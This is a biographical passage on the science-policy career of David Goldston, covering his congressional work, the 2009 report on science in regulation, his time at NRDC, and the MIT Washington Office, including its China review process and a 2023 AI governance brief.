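In *Getting it across*, Goldston (2008) described the kind of political work he wanted scientists to do. He compared Congress to a semi-permeable membrane, which lets ions through depending on their concentration, the temperature and the pressure. His example was ocean acidification, the change in seawater as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Hardly any scientists were paying attention to it in 2003, but by June 2008 committees in both houses had approved bills to promote research on it.

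He used "concentration" to mean making the issue more potent. The organisers of a 2004 conference in Paris had planned to discuss how the sea might store more carbon. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution and other scientists persuaded them to consider the harm as well. The researchers there also agreed to replace "reduced alkalinity" and other technical terms with "acidification". The new word was easy to understand, sounded alarming and made carbon dioxide seem like a pollutant.

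"Temperature" was press coverage. Britain's Royal Society published a warning in June 2005, and articles followed in *Scientific American* and *The New Yorker*.

The pressure was directed at selected members of Congress and their staffs. After reading an article on the subject, Representative Jay Inslee, a Washington Democrat, held a dinner briefing for a few colleagues in May 2006. COMPASS, a group that connects marine scientists with policy-makers, arranged it and helped the speakers avoid jargon. Caldeira told Goldston that even "water column" could confuse people. A briefing for congressional staff followed the next day. A scientist on a one-year fellowship in a senator's office wrote the first draft of the bill that advanced in 2008.

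Goldston concluded that a new issue needs a few devoted people on the right committees more than it needs broad support. He also thought the scientists had protected their credibility by admitting that the chemistry was much more certain than the biological effects, and by keeping their findings separate from their policy opinions.

This is a convincing account of one success, but Goldston did not compare it with a campaign that had used the same methods and failed. Acidification was also an easy case, because a research bill costs little and regulates nobody. He acknowledged this limit, writing that acting on the problem would require a debate in the whole Congress about matters far beyond science. Congress passed the research measure in March 2009, but a much larger bill to cap greenhouse gases failed in the Senate the following year.

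### The 2009 report on science in regulation

Goldston next directed the Science for Policy Project at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in 2008 and 2009. The project proposed that federal agencies adopt procedures for separating science from politics, as Caldeira had chosen to do in his own work. Boehlert and Donald Kennedy, a former editor of the journal *Science*, co-chaired its panel. The members listed in the center's *Science For Policy Project Interim Report* (2009) included Linda Fisher of the chemical company DuPont, Kevin Knobloch of the Union of Concerned Scientists and John Graham, who had overseen regulation in Bush's White House.

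The panel published *Improving the Use of Science in Regulatory Policy* on 5 August 2009. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Science for Policy Project* (2009) summarizes a familiar dispute in which officials claim that science required their decision, so their opponents attack the science. As a result, needed rules may stall and dubious ones may get through. The panel gave the same answer Goldston had given in the smog column, that science "can inform some policy choices, but it can't determine them", as quoted by Viadero (2009) in *Science and Policy Shouldn’t Mix, Panel Says*.

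The panel therefore wanted agencies to separate the scientific questions in a proposed rule from the policy ones. For ozone, scientists would estimate the harm at each level, and the administrator would explain how much harm was acceptable and why. According to the press release posted by Pielke (2009), a member of the panel, scientific advisory committees should consist solely of people with relevant scientific expertise. A company or an environmental group would have to argue for its preferred policy elsewhere. The panel also called for better disclosure and transparency. Disclosure lets outsiders take an adviser's financial ties into account, though it does not remove a conflict of interest.

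In the Center for Progressive Reform's *A New Look at Science in Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Wendy Wagner, another panel member, admitted her bias and called the report a "terrific contribution". She thought it narrowed the range of credible positions on how much oversight regulatory science needs. Agreement among people as far apart as Graham and Knobloch was an achievement. Applying the principle is harder, because policy judgments also enter the scientific stage, for instance when advisers decide which studies to trust or what to assume where data are missing.

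The report was not binding, and its influence on agencies is hard to isolate because the administration had already started its own work on scientific integrity. President Obama issued a memorandum on the subject on 9 March 2009, the day before the panel's interim report. In December 2010, OSTP told agencies to choose advisers for their expertise and to publish waivers of conflict-of-interest rules, which was close to the panel's thinking.

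The 2009 report most clearly influenced another private group, a roundtable of people from industry, government and non-profit organisations convened by the Keystone Center. The roundtable built on the report in its own recommendations on expert panels and reviews of evidence, according to LePree, in *New report aims to improve the science behind regulatory decision-making*. The underlying complaint persisted after both reports. In *Science in Regulation*, Wagner (2013) observed that critics had spent three decades faulting agencies for not making clear what part science played in their decisions.

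### At the Natural Resources Defense Council

Goldston joined NRDC on 6 July 2009, a month before the panel published its report. He was NRDC's first director of government affairs, in charge of its strategy towards Congress and the Obama administration. He told NRDC that after years of stalemate it seemed time "to jump back into the fray". He kept writing his *Nature* column for his first four months there, so he was commenting on science policy while running an advocacy group's lobbying. From 2014 he also headed NRDC's Center for Policy Advocacy, which oversaw the group's political arm, the NRDC Action Fund.

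The House had passed the greenhouse gas bill ten days before he started. The bill then died in the Senate, and Republicans won the House in November 2010. Goldston was soon defending existing environmental law, as he had done in 1995. The main threat this time was a set of bills to change how agencies make rules. The most far-reaching was the REINS Act, short for "Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny".

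Agencies write rules under laws that Congress has already passed, and a rule normally takes effect unless Congress votes to block it. The REINS Act would have required both houses to approve a major rule within a fixed time before it could take effect, so either house could have stopped one by not acting. Major rules are broadly those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more.

In *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, Goldston (2011) opposed the bill and said he was drawing on his years as a congressional aide as much as on NRDC's views. In July, in *Testimony before the Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee*, he said that a group of related bills would all make it harder for agencies to carry out their legal duty to protect the public, and that the market alone could not produce clean air or clean water. He did not defend every existing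 rule, and in a post for NRDC he accepted Obama's review of old regulations as, on the whole, a genuine effort to update them, because it let agencies rely on their own expertise.

The House Judiciary Committee also heard from David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had been an NRDC lawyer in the 1970s. Schoenbrod has long argued that Congress passes popular but vague laws and leaves the painful choices to agencies. Members then take credit for clean air and blame the agency for the cost, whereas a required vote would make them answer for both. Gattuso (2013), testifying for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *REINS Act of 2013*, presented a later version of the bill as a way to promote jobs and growth.

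Schoenbrod's argument is awkward for Goldston, who had insisted in *Nature* that the strictness of a pollution limit is a policy choice. If so, elected members have a strong claim to make that choice. The best answer is that Congress makes it when it passes a law such as the Clean Air Act, and can later amend the law. The REINS Act would have let one house block the law's application without repealing anything. The EPA riders of 1995 had worked in much the same way.

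The House passed the REINS Act in December 2011 and again in 2013, but it did not become law. Goldston returned to a Judiciary subcommittee in July 2013 to oppose the Regulatory Accountability Act, which would have added new steps to rule-making. He called it an "anthology of bad ideas" in prepared remarks quoted in NRDC's *Misleading U.S. House Bill Would Block Safeguards for the Public* (2013), and suggested renaming it the "Regulatory Atrophy Act". He stayed at NRDC until 2017, when he left for MIT.

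## The MIT Washington Office and after, 2017–2026

Goldston became director of the MIT Washington Office on 1 May 2017, succeeding William Bonvillian, who had stepped down in January after 11 years. MIT founded the office in 1991 as part of its president's office. Its staff bring the findings of MIT researchers to the White House, Congress and the federal research agencies, and they tell MIT's leaders and faculty about federal decisions that affect science and engineering. In his *Letter regarding the new director of MIT's Washington Office*, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, credited the office with helping to shape federal policy on subjects from advanced manufacturing to the science of learning.

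Goldston started just after President Trump had proposed steep cuts to many of the agencies that fund research. Reif had warned in March that such a budget would damage the country's position in science. In MIT News' *David Goldston to lead MIT Washington Office*, Goldston said that universities were finding it harder than in recent years, and maybe harder than ever, to work out "what their posture in Washington is". He said the range of the work had attracted him. "The office isn't narrowly lobbying for MIT," he said, and it also dealt with issues that affected education and science in general.

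Lobbying for research funding in general also serves MIT's own interests, because MIT competes for federal grants and gains when Congress gives the NSF more money. The competition is also a good reason for a broad approach. Congress mostly sets totals for the research agencies and lets them choose among proposals, so a university that lobbied only for its own share would have little to ask for and few allies.

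### Teaching researchers to lobby

At MIT, Goldston could show scientists how to lobby Congress, which he had urged in *Nature* that they do. He worked with the Science Policy Initiative, a group of MIT students and postdoctoral researchers interested in government, and had named the group as one of the attractions of the job.

The group ran two five-day science policy "bootcamps". Bonvillian, by then an MIT lecturer, taught the January course, which students could take for credit. According to the MIT Science Policy Initiative, demand was high enough to add a second, non-credit course in the spring, which Goldston taught.

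His schedule for March 2024, which the MIT Science Policy Initiative (2024) sent to applicants, covered the subjects of his career. The course opened with Vannevar Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier*, then turned to the federal research budget. A session on science in regulation used the EPA's 1997 proposals on ozone and fine particles. Students read about the Advanced Technology Program, one of the cost-sharing schemes the parties fought over in the 1990s, for technology policy. Goldston left one of the last sessions open for either artificial intelligence or a new federal agency for health research.

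Each spring the group also took researchers to Congress. In April 2022, 16 researchers met 34 congressional offices after the Washington Office briefed them on specific appropriations requests, according to the MIT Office of Graduate Education's *MIT students and postdocs advocate for increased federal support of scientific research*. Two years later, 26 researchers met 85 offices. Several science agencies' budgets had just been cut, and the visitors asked for $89.46 billion for 11 agencies in the 2025 fiscal year, as MIT News' *Advocating for science funding on Capitol Hill* reported. The Washington Office had helped train them in how Congress appropriates money and what its staff do. That October the office and the student group also arranged a tour of federal agencies, described in MIT News' *MIT's Science Policy Initiative holds 14th annual Executive Visit Days*. The 22 participants visited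 NASA, the EPA and the White House science office, among others.

It is not known whether the meetings won any money for research. MIT's accounts of them rely on participants, who enjoyed themselves and thought congressional staff were interested. Goldston's account of ocean acidification gives some reason to doubt that the meetings led to funding. He thought an issue needed a few devoted allies, and a single round of visits rarely produces them. But the trips did introduce young researchers to careers in policy.

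### Research ties with China

Early in 2021, Reif asked eight people to advise him on how MIT should deal with China. Richard Lester, who oversaw MIT's international activities, and Lily Tsai, a political scientist who became chair of the faculty that year, led the group. Goldston was the only member who was not a professor. The question mattered a great deal to MIT, where 816 graduate students, about 11 per cent of the total, and 19 per cent of postdoctoral researchers came from China in the 2021–22 academic year, according to *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022).

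Many officials thought the Chinese government was using American campuses to obtain technology, a concern the group took seriously. But after a series of arrests and failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, many researchers thought the US government was treating ordinary scientific exchange as a crime. The group recommended that MIT continue to work with China but choose its projects more carefully.

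MIT had already been reviewing every proposed formal project with China since 2019 for risks to national security, human rights and the economy. Lester, Tsai and colleagues (2023), the same eight people, explained the procedure in the journal *Science*. The researcher who would lead a project describes its expected benefits, since that person usually knows the science and the partner's abilities best. But researchers seldom know a partner's obligations to the Chinese government or the Communist Party, so MIT consults regional experts and its Washington Office about those. Committees of faculty and administrators review the proposal. A few senior administrators decide the hardest cases, using their judgment because there are no standard rules, and they must also consider what MIT would lose by refusing. By 2023 MIT had approved many projects, rejected some and attached conditions to others.

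The group ruled out certain partners, including China's military research institutes, its defence universities and companies that supply its armed forces with military technology. It also told MIT not to train graduates of the civilian defence universities or people known to work for Chinese military or security institutions.

The rule about graduates is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Lester and colleagues argued that anyone the government has admitted to the country should be free to join any unclassified research project that export controls allow. They called it "deeply problematic and corrosive" to bar people from fields of research because of their nationality. The rule is based on where someone studied rather than on nationality, and a university may choose its own students. But it still excludes people for a choice they may have made at eighteen, regardless of what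 they have done since.

The group also had a political purpose, which it stated openly. It thought universities could win policy-makers' confidence by managing the risks themselves, and might then avoid heavier federal rules. It asked federal agencies to be careful about extending controls on unclassified information and to stop requiring universities to select researchers by national origin. Universities naturally prefer to regulate themselves, but MIT could point to projects it had already turned down even though federal rules allowed them.

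### The AI policy brief

In 2023 the Washington Office and MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing took up the regulation of artificial intelligence. They circulated a draft policy brief on 26 September and finished a revised version on 28 November. Goldston wrote it with Dan Huttenlocher, the college's dean, and Asu Ozdaglar, its deputy dean, who also headed MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department (EECS). A committee of MIT scholars advised them. In *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*, published by EECS, Goldston said that MIT had expertise and was among those creating the technology that raised these issues, so "we feel an obligation to help address them."

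In *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023), Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, which they considered vital to its economy and security, but they recognised that poorly supervised AI could damage both. They also wanted AI to bring broad benefits, which meant protecting safety, privacy and democratic values and sharing the economic gains.

Their first step was to apply existing law. If the law regulates something people do, it should also regulate the use of AI to do it, and the same agency should be in charge. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would continue to oversee AI that helps doctors diagnose patients. Government bodies would have to follow the same principle when using AI in policing or setting bail.

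The European Union was then writing a separate law for AI. Huttenlocher and his co-authors thought their approach would cover many high-risk uses from the start, because fields such as medicine and finance already had regulations. It would also stop companies from avoiding a rule by giving the work to a machine. They admitted that some laws depend on a person's intent, which an AI system does not have, although its developer or user may. They wanted stricter rules where AI can do things that people cannot, such as surveillance on a huge scale. They also wanted to require clear labels on AI-generated images and hidden marks that software could detect.

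A regulator can apply existing law only if it knows what a system is for. Providers would therefore have to state a system's intended purpose before releasing it. This is easy for software that reads X-rays, but the maker of a chatbot cannot list everything people will use it for. For general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, the brief's main example, the three authors suggested that the government ask about particular uses. A provider might have to disclose whether it meant its system to give medical advice, and add safeguards against uses it did not intend. It might also have to test the system with a limited group before general release and monitor it afterwards, as drug companies often do.

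Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds on another's system. The paper called such a combination an "AI stack" and gave the example of a hiring tool built on GPT-4. The company that provided the tool and the employer that used it would be mainly responsible for the results. If GPT-4 did not perform as promised, its maker might share the responsibility. The company building the tool should therefore ask how the underlying system would handle hiring and obtain legally enforceable guarantees.

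Under the paper's proposal, users would be to blame in a "fork in the toaster" situation, when they use a product in a plainly irresponsible way. But blaming them would be fair only if they knew what a toaster is and why electricity is dangerous. In most cases, the provider would be responsible unless it could show that the user should have known better and that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

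Audits would check whether a system worked as claimed. Auditors would first have to decide what to look for, such as bias, and what data to use. Testing a hiring tool before release can catch problems early, but the test applicants may differ from the people who later apply. Auditing it after release avoids that problem but may require confidential information from the employer. Because a company can design an audit to hide a fault, the authors wanted public standards. They suggested that NIST or a non-profit body, like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies, could help write them. The government could require audits for risky uses, or courts could impose heavier liability on companies that skipped them.

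The last proposal was for a possible new federal agency with as narrow a scope as practicable. It would handle problems that existing regulators and audits did not cover, and its technical staff could advise other agencies. A federally supervised industry body might do much of the detailed work, as one does in regulating US stockbrokers. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that this would not mean "handing over the keys to the store", because the government would charter and oversee the body.

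The scheme depends heavily on contracts. A small company that builds a hiring tool has little power to demand guarantees from the maker of GPT-4, and if it cannot get them, the company and the employer using the tool will carry most of the risk. Huttenlocher and colleagues wrote that the approach would work only if buyers could make effective demands and enforce the terms, but they did not settle how to give buyers that power. On several other points, they offered regulation and court decisions as options without choosing between them, and they left the hardest decisions to Congress.

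The dangers the brief covers also reflect the concerns of 2023. It discusses deep fakes, biased decisions, loss of privacy and copyright infringement, but not AI systems that break into computer networks or act against their operators' instructions. It is not obvious which existing regulator would handle such systems.

Goldston described the committee as people who knew the technology and were still "saying that AI needs oversight". This argument is effective with politicians who worry that regulation will stifle an industry, but it is in slight tension with his *Nature* columns, where he had warned against using scientific authority to settle policy questions. People who understand how a language model works do not necessarily know how much risk the public should accept from it. However, the committee also included economists and a political scientist, and Huttenlocher said that governing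 AI would require people who think about society and technology together.

Three people signed the brief, so no one can safely attribute a particular passage to Goldston. Its reliance on existing agencies does fit what he told Congress in 2011, when he defended the agencies' ability to carry out the laws they administered. He and five MIT colleagues also wrote one of the shorter briefs that accompanied it, *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12 Education*, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs*.

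### Departure and later roles

On 13 February 2025, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, announced in a letter to the university that Goldston was stepping down. MIT had also sent out two letters that week about the National Institutes of Health, which on 7 February had announced a 15 per cent limit on "indirect costs", the part of a grant that pays for laboratories and administration. No source connects Goldston's departure with the dispute over the limit, and Kornbluth gave no reason for his departure when she wrote about it again in October.

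The dispute continued after Goldston's tenure. Other agencies soon announced similar limits, and MIT joined lawsuits against the Department of Energy over indirect costs and against the NSF over its funding cuts. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that blocked the limit at the National Institutes of Health, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026).

MIT did not immediately replace Goldston. Kornbluth created a more senior post, vice president for government affairs, responsible for state and city relations as well as the Washington Office. Maria Zuber, her adviser on science and technology policy, oversaw the Washington staff and their strategy during the search. Karen Knutson took up the post on 1 November 2025.

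Knutson, like Goldston, had spent years working for Republicans in Congress, including four as chief of staff to Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. But while Goldston had come to MIT from an environmental group, Knutson had most recently led government affairs at the oil company Chevron. MIT Divest, a campus group that opposes ties to fossil fuel companies, called the appointment "shameful", according to The Tech's *Karen Knutson appointed as Vice President for Government Affairs* (2025). Zuber defended the appointment, citing Knutson's experience in government and industry. That November MIT was advertising for a new director of the Washington Office, who would report to Knutson.

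The Keystone Policy Center, a non-profit that brings opposing groups together on policy questions, dates Goldston's retirement from the post to May 2025. This fits Kornbluth's letters if he stopped running the office in February and formally retired in the spring. The April 2026 date in Green Seal's biography is probably a mistake for April 2025, which would nearly match Keystone's date.

Since leaving MIT, Goldston has been a consultant for the Association of American Universities, with the title of senior advisor. The association represents leading research universities and was one of the groups MIT joined in suing the NSF. He is also a trustee of Keystone, whose earlier roundtable built on his 2009 report about science in regulation. Green Seal lists him on its website but does not give his title there. Both organisations' biographies list him as a member of the advisory committee for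 Climate Crossroads, a National Academies climate initiative.
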